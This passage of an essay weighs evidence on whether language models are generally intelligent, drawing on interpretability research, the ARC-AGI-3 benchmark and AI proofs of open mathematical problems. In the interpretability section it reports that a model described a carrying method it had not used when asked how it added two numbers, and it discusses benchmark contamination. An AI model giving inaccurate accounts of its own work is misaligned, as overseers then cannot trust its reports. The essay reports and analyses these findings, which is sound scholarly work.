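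Ned Block imagines a machine that stores every possible conversation of a given length, such as an hour, in which one side always replies sensibly. To reply, it finds a stored conversation that begins like the current one and gives the next line. Its replies are always sensible, but all the intelligence in them belongs to the people who wrote them. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

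No one could build this machine. If a judge had only ten sensible choices for each word, there would be 10^80 possible messages of 80 words, roughly as many as there are atoms in the visible universe. Maudlin accepts this but says it is irrelevant, because the table shows that good output alone can't amount to intelligence. Another commenter asked whether he would ever call a system very unlike a person intelligent based on its performance alone, and he said no.

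*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. But even if Block is right that perfect behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence, this does little to weaken the essay's argument, because Chen and colleagues use behaviour as evidence for intelligence, in an inference to the best explanation. Similarly, a doctor can diagnose a broken wrist from pain and swelling without thinking that a fracture is nothing more than those symptoms, and the bare possibility of another cause doesn't make the diagnosis unreasonable. However, the essay does invite Block's objection, because it starts by defining general intelligence in terms of what a system can do.

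Maudlin adds that LLMs have now shown an unintelligent system can produce generally good output without being larger than the universe. This assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is what he needs to establish. He is right that ruling out the giant table leaves other unintelligent processes to consider, but someone has to say what they are and why we should expect them to work on new questions.

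Block also rejects the idea that an intelligent being has to work the way we do. He imagines Martians who trade with us, enjoy our films and write for our journals. Psychologists from both planets then discover that the two species think by quite different mechanisms. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude from this that the Martians weren't intelligent. So the response would have to show that the models' process is more like the table's than the Martians', not just that it differs from people's.

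### Vannacci's objection

In a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci objects that the essay by Chen and colleagues treats both people and LLMs as black boxes, when only the human mind is one. He argues that we don't fully understand how people think, so we have no rival explanation for their intelligent behaviour. But engineers designed LLMs, and we know they operate by "statistical optimization of token prediction". Vannacci believes this is enough to explain LLMs' behaviour without appealing to understanding. He says that establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

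In a longer Italian version, Vannacci adds that a complicated system isn't necessarily mysterious. We may not be able to retrace each step that led to an answer, but we still know the system's architecture and goal. He doesn't rule out AGI in principle.

His argument is a good reason to be cautious about anything a model could have copied. If a model writes that it feels lonely, imitation is enough to explain the sentence, because its training text included many people saying they were lonely. For the same reason, Maudlin is partly right that we should consider where behaviour came from.

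Judging a model's abilities by its training goal alone generally confuses that goal with the mechanism that training produces. Someone who knows only that a model learned to predict text can't work out whether it will add 512 and 389 correctly. Leon Bergen, one of the essay's authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building these systems.

The standard Vannacci proposes is also impossible to meet. A computer's mechanism would account for everything the computer did even if it were undeniably intelligent. If neuroscientists ever fully explain how the brain works, we won't conclude that people were never intelligent.

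### What researchers have found inside models

Researchers have started to work out how some models get their answers. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three fairly small models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1-8B 98.0%. The scores alone don't rule out memorisation, because there are so few of these sums that most could have appeared in the training text.

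The models represented numbers along something like a spiral staircase. Height corresponded to a number's size, and position around the stairs corresponded to where it fell in repeating cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The cycle of 10 works like a clock face with ten hours. To find the last digit of 36 + 59, you would start at 6 and move forward nine hours to reach 5.

To check whether GPT-J used the spiral, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum and replaced its internal record of the first number with another number's position on the spiral. The model's preference moved towards the answer to the sum with the new number. The effect was 86% as large as when they copied in the new number's complete internal record.

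This is strong evidence that these models, at least, don't just look up sums in a table. The spiral worked less well for division and some other tasks, and other researchers think models add by combining many rules of thumb instead of following one algorithm. The results also count against Vannacci's argument. All three models learned to predict text, yet one added almost perfectly while another got nearly a quarter of the sums wrong, so their shared goal can't explain how well each one adds.

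In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, where they work. They found that it adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates that the total is near 92, and the other works out that the last digit must be 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9. The model combines these results to get 95.

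The second path does use a look-up table, but a small one for single digits, like the one children memorise. The model also uses this table for tasks that don't look like arithmetic. The part for 6 and 9 became active when the model was about to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Journal volumes usually come out once a year, and 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When the researchers swapped in the part for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. This is a modest example of a skill carrying over to a different setting, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model only puts words next to their likely neighbours.

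In another test, the model had to complete a sentence with the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The researchers found an intermediate step that represented Texas. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model used a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route, so reasoning and association can occur together. In about half of the poems the researchers examined, the model had also picked possible rhymes before it began the line.

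Lindsey and colleagues report signs of primitive circuits that track what a model knows, which weakens the claim that its expressions of doubt are unconnected to what it knows. Without the formatting of a chat, the model completed a sentence about an unknown man called Michael Batkin by saying he plays pickleball. As an assistant, it replied that it couldn't find a record of him. The second answer came from further training. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc think such training merely adjusts statistical tendencies, but if the adjustment makes a model decline questions it can't answer, it has changed the ability in dispute.

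When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which wasn't the method it had used. So a model's explanation of its answer is weak evidence of how it reached that answer. This is a problem for the essay if it relies on such explanations, and also for the news-rating study, which drew conclusions from the reasons models gave.

Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases to present. They studied the model through a simplified copy, then checked the main findings on the original. The results show that models can contain real procedures, but not that most answers come from such procedures. Newer models may work differently.

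### Strange processes and strange mistakes

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence outwardly familiar if it acts like us and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. Current AI is often outwardly familiar but works by different mechanisms.

Changes to a photograph too slight for a person to notice can make an image-labeling program call a strawberry a toy poodle. Critics, including Marcus, have taken such mistakes as signs that the programs have only a superficial grasp of what they label. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite later experiments showing that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. They also point out that people have blind spots too, and that nobody takes optical illusions as proof that people lack general intelligence.

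This view supports the essay's claim that intelligence needn't work as ours does. It also gives the response a better argument than the one it makes. If a model reaches the same answers as we do by a different process, we should expect it to make different mistakes, which a test designed around human mistakes may miss. We can then learn something about a system from behaviour similar to ours, but less than we could learn about a person from the same behaviour.

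How much correct answers show about the process behind them depends on which new tasks we try. The philosopher Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes, seems to hold that internal processes matter only as far as they affect actual and potential behaviour. This view may not hold for every mental state, but it suits the abilities named in the response, because a system that can't correct its errors or generalise reliably will give wrong answers on some tasks, and researchers can look for them.

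## Unfamiliar puzzles: the ARC-AGI-3 results

The fifth premise of the response is that current systems lack flexible, reliable competence in the real world. A puzzle game can test flexibility, though not in the real world, if the player has never seen the game and nobody explains the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, released a benchmark made of such games, ARC-AGI-3, on 25 March 2026. The best models scored below 1% at the time, which was good evidence for the response. By November one had scored 100%, so the benchmark is now good evidence against the response, at least for anyone who accepts how the foundation tested the later models.

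### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers left out words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go". The games require only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and unsupported things fall.

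Anyone can play ls20, one of the public games. The first screen shows a maze, a small block, some coloured shapes and a symbol in the corner. Pressing a key moves the block, and each move shortens a bar. When the block touches one of the shapes, the symbol in the corner rotates. A box elsewhere in the maze contains a similar symbol that faces another way. A player who connects these facts will touch the shape until the two symbols match and then steer the block into the box, which ends the level. If the bar runs out first, the player loses one of three lives. Later levels add shapes that change the symbol in other ways, so the player must plan a route that makes the right changes in time.

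Pressing keys at random wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 tries. The designers tolerate this because the first level is a tutorial, but they generally wanted random play to win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

The foundation tells a model in the prompt that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but the model has to work out what winning means. The response objects that language models depend on people to formulate their tasks, and the games test this dependence directly, though on a small scale.

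### Why most of the games are secret

AI models had already reached high scores on two of the foundation's benchmarks. In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, the player sees a few pairs of small coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Scores rose only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in early 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). Then OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing power. ARC-AGI-2 used harder puzzles of the same kind, which took people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. The winner of the foundation's 2025 contest solved 24% of them, and GPT-6.2 now scores 95.8%.

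Both benchmarks used secret test puzzles, so no model could have memorised the answers. But the foundation came to believe that companies had trained their models, deliberately or not, on so many similar puzzles that the secret ones no longer required much adaptation. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 wrote that 3 stood for green and 6 for magenta. This is the benchmark's colour code, and the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark's name.

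For ARC-AGI-3 the foundation therefore published only 25 games and kept 110 secret. The secret games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones, so practice on the public games should help less. The foundation uses 55 of the secret games to test commercial models, which run on the companies' own computers, so there is a small risk that the games will leak. The other 55 are for a contest in which the entrants' software runs offline.

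### What counts as human level

Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one. A typical person might not be able to solve them all.

The scoring reflects Chollet's view that intelligence is the efficient acquisition of skill. For each level, the foundation takes roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished it. It divides this number by the model's number of actions and squares the result, so a model that needs twice as many actions gets a quarter of the marks. Later levels count for more. Suppose a game has five levels, with weights of 1 to 5. A model matches the human standard on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions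 on the fourth and never finishes the fifth:

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15 = 0.47

The model scores 47%, although it finished four of the five levels.

Most people would also fall well short of 100% under these rules. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48%. The standard is based on people who finished the level, while the average also includes those who got stuck or gave up. A score of 100% means playing about as efficiently as a typical successful player on every level of every game.

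The foundation counts only actions that affect the game, so a model can think for any length of time between moves, at any cost, without lowering its score. Measured by cost, people were still far more efficient. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the human testers earned less than $21 per game on average, including the $5 bonus for each game they solved.

### How the scores rose

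Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch, 0.5%. The foundation later studied 160 runs by two newer models, which also scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the foundation traced their failures to faulty reasoning. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%.

This puzzled OpenAI, because Sol had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this to the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test. The foundation's harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

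The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most 42 screens. The sixth level of one public game takes a person about 50 actions, so the harness would have dropped the start of the level before a model playing equally well reached the end.

OpenAI switched on two settings it already used in its own products. One retains the model's reasoning between moves. The other, called compaction, summarises a long record instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output fell to about a sixth of its previous level. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet, who accepted such settings as fair if nobody had developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer could use them. He acknowledged "a potential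 parity issue" when companies use different settings.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the foundation tested it in two ways. The standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning between moves and uses compaction, much as OpenAI had done with Sol. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Astra also used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels.

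The foundation announced its results for the year on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the newer models' scores with the standard harness, and ARC Prize's own results page confirms the 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These are scores on the secret games:

| Model | Released or tested in 2026 | Foundation's own harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
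| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The results page doesn't list the harness behind Fable's 97.7%. It is probably the adapter, because the page's figure for Gemini 4 Argon matches the adapter score that Faisal reports. If so, the choice of harness changes which model comes first, because Fable leads by 11 points with the standard harness but trails slightly with the adapter.

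### Memory or scaffolding

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% is larger than most differences between rival models, and people disagree about what it means. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. That is 34 points higher than it scored at maximum effort with the standard harness. She also notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses.

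The complaint about that comparison is right, but the article's title goes too far. The adapter contains no information about the games and can't choose a move. Sol had the same two kinds of help in July and scored only 38.3%, on games that are easier than the secret ones, so most of the improvement from there to 99.9% must come from Astra. With the foundation's own harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still an eightfold increase. If the average tester gets no more than 48% on the harder secret games, Astra beat that average even without the adapter.

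One can defend the adapter as ordinary memory. Someone who forgot their plan after every key press would play ls20 badly, but we wouldn't conclude that they couldn't learn. The settings are general, since OpenAI also uses them for conversations and programming. This kind of memory can also be simple. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) had a model with freely available weights record each game's rules, rejected guesses and useful bits of code in its own files. The model scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, running offline on a single graphics card.

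The critics see the adapter as outside help, of the kind the response calls scaffolding. Astra's internal numbers don't change while it plays, so everything it learns about a game is in text and stored reasoning that other software has to preserve. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call this a "capability contortion", since it makes up for the model's lack of lasting memory. Playing fifty of these games would probably make a person better at such games in general, but it doesn't improve a model that starts each one afresh.

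The standard harness also shows a weakness in Astra that defenders of the adapter tend to overlook. Astra can still keep information under this harness, because it can put anything in its notes. A person who knew that they would soon forget everything else would write very careful notes, but Astra's presumably often left out something it later needed. Working out what to write down under an unusual handicap is a good example of flexibility. Raising the effort setting from medium to maximum increased the score on the standard harness from 38.6% to 62.7%, while the scores with the adapter were nearly the same at both settings.

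Even so, "memory" seems a more accurate name for the adapter, because it gives the model no ideas about how to play. Some other harnesses do. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three public games, and in a variant of another public game it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. In a different game, the same model scored 0.0% with or without it. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. Their scores are for the public games, and they reran a game with a stronger model if the first score was below 80%. In both cases, people had supplied part of the method, so the scores partly reflect their intelligence. The foundation wants to exclude that contribution from its main leaderboard, and the response's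 complaint about scaffolding is justified here.

### Astra's notes and Marcus's reaction

The foundation was struck by how Astra kept track of each game by turning it into a compact symbolic world model, a description of the game's parts and rules used to predict what an action will do. In a game called s5i5, Astra wrote notes in its own shorthand. One began "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1", recording the level, the direction a central part was pointing and the lengths of some moving pieces. Astra also noted which control performed which operation.

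Notes like these are better evidence of how a model reached an answer than explanations given afterwards. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its addition, for example, could be false without making the sum wrong. But with the standard harness, Astra has to rely on its notes for much of what it can't see on the screen, so false notes would lead to bad moves. The notes don't show everything that happens in the model, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that it only matches familiar patterns, because they describe how new games worked.

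Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published the day Astra came out, Marcus (2026) called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product now built them. He was impressed by the system and thought it was probably a genuine advance. But he wrote that success on ARC-AGI was not proof of AGI, "despite the name of the task", and that "THE key question" was how robust the new ability is. He labelled the post very tentative, partly because OpenAI had said little about how Astra works and had given early access to enthusiasts but not sceptics.

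This position is more careful than the fifth premise, because Marcus now accepted that a system could build models of unfamiliar games and asked how far that ability extends. Constantin reports that the foundation doesn't claim Astra is AGI either.

Marcus expected "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world, and the best performance in verifiable domains, where a computer can check whether an answer is right. ARC-AGI-3 fits this prediction well, because a player can see immediately when a level of a game is complete, while a business plan or a difficult conversation has no such signal of success.

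### How far the ability carries

Astra did well on nearly all of the 55 secret games, which is some evidence of robustness because they differ from one another and from the public games. But the games all use the same grid, the same few controls and the same division into levels, so the results don't show how well Astra would do in a different format.

As an example from outside the benchmark, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. This was a single success shared by a user, and because the game is a sequel, the model probably knew a lot about its predecessor.

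Controlling a robot arm is a much bigger change. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that Astra ranked above all 40 robot-control systems on the September RoboDojo leaderboard, using a simple tool to move the arm one step at a time. Its average success rate was 22.48%, compared with 19.34% for the best of the others. Either side could cite this result, because a general model showed flexibility by outperforming systems made for controlling robots but was unreliable, failing more than three-quarters of the time. The essay's defenders could reply that the essay's criteria leave out skill with physical objects.

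The harness matters for robots too. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) found that with a well-designed harness, examples to learn from and enough time, Astra came close to the maximum on many individual robotics benchmarks. It still had difficulty carrying skills over to other tasks, completing long tasks and recovering from failures. Marcus's question about robustness concerns these kinds of difficulty.

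### Whether any benchmark could satisfy the response

ARC-AGI-3 addresses several of the criticisms of benchmarks in the response. Models can't memorise the secret games, they have to discover the goal, and the scoring penalises blind trial and error. The remaining criticism is that a benchmark isolates a narrow skill from the setting in which people use it. No benchmark can fully avoid this, because every benchmark has a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, which the real world lacks.

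If the response took this to mean that no score could count in favour of general intelligence, it would also have to give up some of its own evidence, because its best examples of fragile performance come from medical benchmarks. It can reasonably give failures more weight, since one careless error on an easy question shows that a system isn't perfectly reliable, while success in 55 games can't show that it can do everything. But if failing a benchmark would have counted against the models, succeeding at it should count at least a little in their favour. In March a critic could have cited the scores below 1% as evidence of inflexibility, and many of those failures turned out to be partly due to the harness.

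Marcus accepts that some tests would count, and he has proposed several, including the ten tasks in his bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. His standard could therefore in principle be met, and it is closer to a varied set of demanding tasks than to any single benchmark.

A better reason to be cautious about Astra's 99.9% is that companies had more than five months between the release of ARC-AGI-3 and Astra's to generate thousands of similar games and train their models on them, whereas the human testers had never heard of the benchmark. The foundation warned about this in its report. It can ban special harnesses from its main leaderboard, but it can't inspect a company's training data. According to a Hacker News commenter who quotes him, Chollet had expected a leading model to master the games in about a year, depending on how much companies targeted them. It took about half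 that time. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained Astra on such games, and the variety of the secret games limits how much such training would help. But because it was possible, the score doesn't show whether Astra succeeded through a general ability to learn new games or through long practice at this kind of game.

A model's score on the day a new benchmark comes out would be more informative, because nobody could have prepared for it. Faisal says the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It is meant to test what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require coming up with a new idea instead of applying a known one. If the models that mastered ARC-AGI-3 do well on it immediately, using only the general memory they already have, the response's claim that they lack flexibility will be much harder to defend. If they start near zero again and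 catch up six months later, Marcus will have a good argument that each success depended on preparation.

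## Open problems in mathematics

When Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus wrote their response, language models had already solved some open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that this shouldn't change anyone's mind about AGI. Citing the mathematician Terence Tao, they say that the proofs came mainly from quickly searching and recombining existing techniques, and they add that some of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure. By December 2026, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, so obscurity no longer explains the results. It is harder to say whether the newer proofs are also recombinations, partly because hardly anyone understands them yet.

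### Results before the response

A website lists 1,179 of Erdős's problems, which range from minor curiosities to central questions, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* On this site, "open" roughly means that at least one mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution without finding one. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of these problems in the existing literature, which was useful but not new mathematics.

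AI systems later produced genuine solutions to some Erdős problems. Aletheia, a system built on Google's Gemini, solved problem 1051, which its developers tentatively described as slightly non-trivial and of mild interest. Other models worked with Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The blog post *Accelerating mathematics* says that the Erdős problems solved this way were usually not that hard, with solutions of a page or two at most. Tao wrote on his blog that some of the easiest remaining problems had turned out to suit AI-assisted approaches.

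The response therefore described these early results fairly. Even in April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) found no single "world-beating breakthrough", though some AI results matched what professional journals publish.

Chen and colleagues put more weight on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems. The organisers set new problems every year, so the models can't simply have remembered the answers. But the problems have known solutions, and contestants get an average of 90 minutes for each. The mathematician Daniel Litt later told Epoch AI that basically every leading model had won gold, and treated this as a baseline for what to expect.

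### The unit distance conjecture

If you draw n points on a sheet of paper, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A large square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because most points have four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

A finer grid gives more pairs. If one unit equals five grid steps, each point has twelve partners, because 5² + 0² and 3² + 4² both equal 25, and the grid has about 6n pairs. Other distances give even more partners, but the number per point in such grids eventually grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, even n^0.001. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of points could exceed this limit on growth.

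On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved this conjecture. The model found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows at least as fast as n^(1 + ε), for some fixed ε above zero. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Will Sawin of Princeton then sharpened each step of the argument and showed that ε can be about 0.014. The advantage is slight for any number of points that people could draw, but the conjecture is about n growing without limit.

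OpenAI quotes a 2005 book that calls this problem "possibly the best known (and simplest to explain) problem in combinatorial geometry".

The response's point about recombination fits the result better. Marcus wrote about the result the next day in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, quoting Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who had reviewed the model's full output. Bloom credited the model's patience, its familiarity with a vast range of techniques and its persistence with approaches that people might dismiss. The model tried to disprove Erdős's conjecture, which most people who worked on the problem had believed and tried to prove.

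But those techniques had been available to everyone, and the model applied ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, which Quanta Magazine (2026) called innovative. According to the Mathematical Association of America's account (MAA), a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity. Experts evidently learned something from the proof, since The Decoder reports that within a week people had adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture.

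Marcus considers the proof AI-assisted, while OpenAI and the nine outside mathematicians who examined it present it as AI-generated. The computer scientist Cal Newport, whom Marcus quotes, points out that mathematicians found the counterexample in a long transcript of the model's reasoning and rewrote it as a proper proof. That is real work, but "AI-generated" seems the fairer description because the model came up with the idea, which people had missed for 80 years. Marcus's complaint about the missing failures is stronger, since nobody outside OpenAI knew how many other problems the model had tried, so there was "a numerator but not a denominator".

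### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn several numbers into the same number of new ones, using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks space around each point. If it is never zero, the map is reversible near each point, meaning that different inputs that are close enough together never give the same output. According to the conjecture, the map must then be reversible everywhere. This is easy to prove for one variable, because a polynomial whose slope is never zero (even for complex numbers) is a straight line.

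On 20 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a map of three variables that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable:

F(x, y, z) = (A, B, C), where

A = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

B = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

C = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map is invertible near every point. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse overall. Readers can check this by hand. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, although the two-dimensional case is still open.

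Tao explains the counterexample in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). He thinks a brute-force search was very unlikely to find it, because about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant have to cancel out for a map of this size, and each of the map's three formulas has at most 120 coefficients to adjust.

Mathematicians have since found a more natural way to see why the map works. Multiplying x − 1 by (x − 2)(x − 3) gives x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6, and so does multiplying x − 2 or x − 3 by the product of the other two factors. Three different pairs of a linear and a quadratic polynomial therefore have the same product.

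Multiplication can still be reversed locally, as long as the linear polynomial's root differs from the quadratic's roots. A slight change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so you can still tell which one belonged to the linear polynomial. But the conjecture concerns ordinary three-dimensional space, and the set of all such pairs is a different, larger space. Tao shows that polynomial formulas can turn one slice of that larger space into ordinary space. He calls this a "miracle" and says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

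Tao's explanation uses only old tools, including the multiplication of polynomials taught in school. Generations of specialists had missed this combination, so calling the counterexample a recombination undersells it. The explanation came after the counterexample, so it doesn't show how Fable reached the map. People also helped to choose the target. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report that Alpöge credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question. They also checked the map with separate software.

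### The Unique Games Conjecture

Both of these results are counterexamples. *OpenAI Model's Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem* (2026) quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who observed in August that the most notable results by language models had tended to be examples or counterexamples. This might have meant that the models were good at finding unusual objects but not at building general theories.

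On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results from another unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted only 78 counterexamples among them, or 21%. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

One of the general proofs settled the Unique Games Conjecture. Suppose each of many towns must choose one of 100 colours for its flag, and rules link pairs of towns. Each rule matches every colour in one town with exactly one colour in the other, so if the first chooses red, the second may have to choose green. If all the rules can be obeyed at once, a solution is easy to find, because one town's colour determines the colours of all the towns linked to it, and there are only 100 colours to try for the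 first town.

Now suppose the best solution breaks 1% of the rules. The conjecture says that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell this case from one in which every solution breaks almost all the rules. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve a huge family of other problems that computer scientists believe have no fast method. If the conjecture and that belief are both right, no fast method can improve even slightly on the standard approximations for many practical optimisation problems.

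In his blog post *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reproduces the first impressions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. Proofs of this kind use codes, ways of writing information so that a few random checks reveal errors. Moshkovitz wrote that the model had invented a completely new code, "not the long code, not the short code", using a strange recursive construction. She also found the paper so badly written that she needed AI to read it, and she found many of its citations irrelevant.

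Her reaction is the best evidence here against the response's claim about recombination, because she knew the existing techniques very well. But she formed her view after one evening, and she still thought a proof with a more natural code might exist. Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the 372 results yet. Someone may later find a familiar idea under the strange notation. People were making progress too. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed out a milestone of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

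The same release included a way to multiply two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, down from roughly n^2.37, using what Aaronson calls a completely different approach. It also included a proof that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory.

Roman Sauer's reaction in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) makes the contrast between recombination and novelty look less useful. He describes one of his favourite tricks, which is to replace a geometric space with an object from another field, ergodic theory. OpenAI's model used it to solve two problems that, he says, "could not be farther apart". Sauer called the solutions deeply creative, and he repeated the common wisdom that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. If that is right, recombining known techniques is a large part of what good mathematicians do. Applying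 a mathematician's method to a problem they never had in mind is also close to the "cross-domain transfer" that the response says is missing, although here the domains are all within mathematics.

### The Riemann hypothesis

About one in 14 whole numbers near a million is prime, and more generally the proportion near x is about 1 in ln x. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is equivalent to the claim that the number of primes up to n never differs from what these proportions predict by much more than the square root of n. Up to a trillion, this means an error of at most very roughly a million in a count of about 38 billion. Riemann's own version is that all the points where a certain function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line.

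In August, Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude improved a related result by building on earlier human work, raising the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. OpenAI's October release showed that no zero could be more than a certain distance from the line.

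On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the whole hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several proof-checking programs accepted it. Hours after the announcement, another mathematician released a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI and shared with colleagues months earlier. Mathematicians are still checking Masullo's proof.

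In March, Tao, the expert whom the response cites, told an interviewer that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they are "pretty sure" a proof needs a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. But that was a prediction, and nobody can yet identify the new idea in the proof. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

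Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem. Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic's proof establishes a stronger bound than OpenAI's. In September, OpenAI had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

According to djbinder, 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems were resolved in the six months to early December, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most resolved in any earlier year was four. The ranking is based on how often papers mention each problem, so none of these was obscure.

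### Problems with checkable answers

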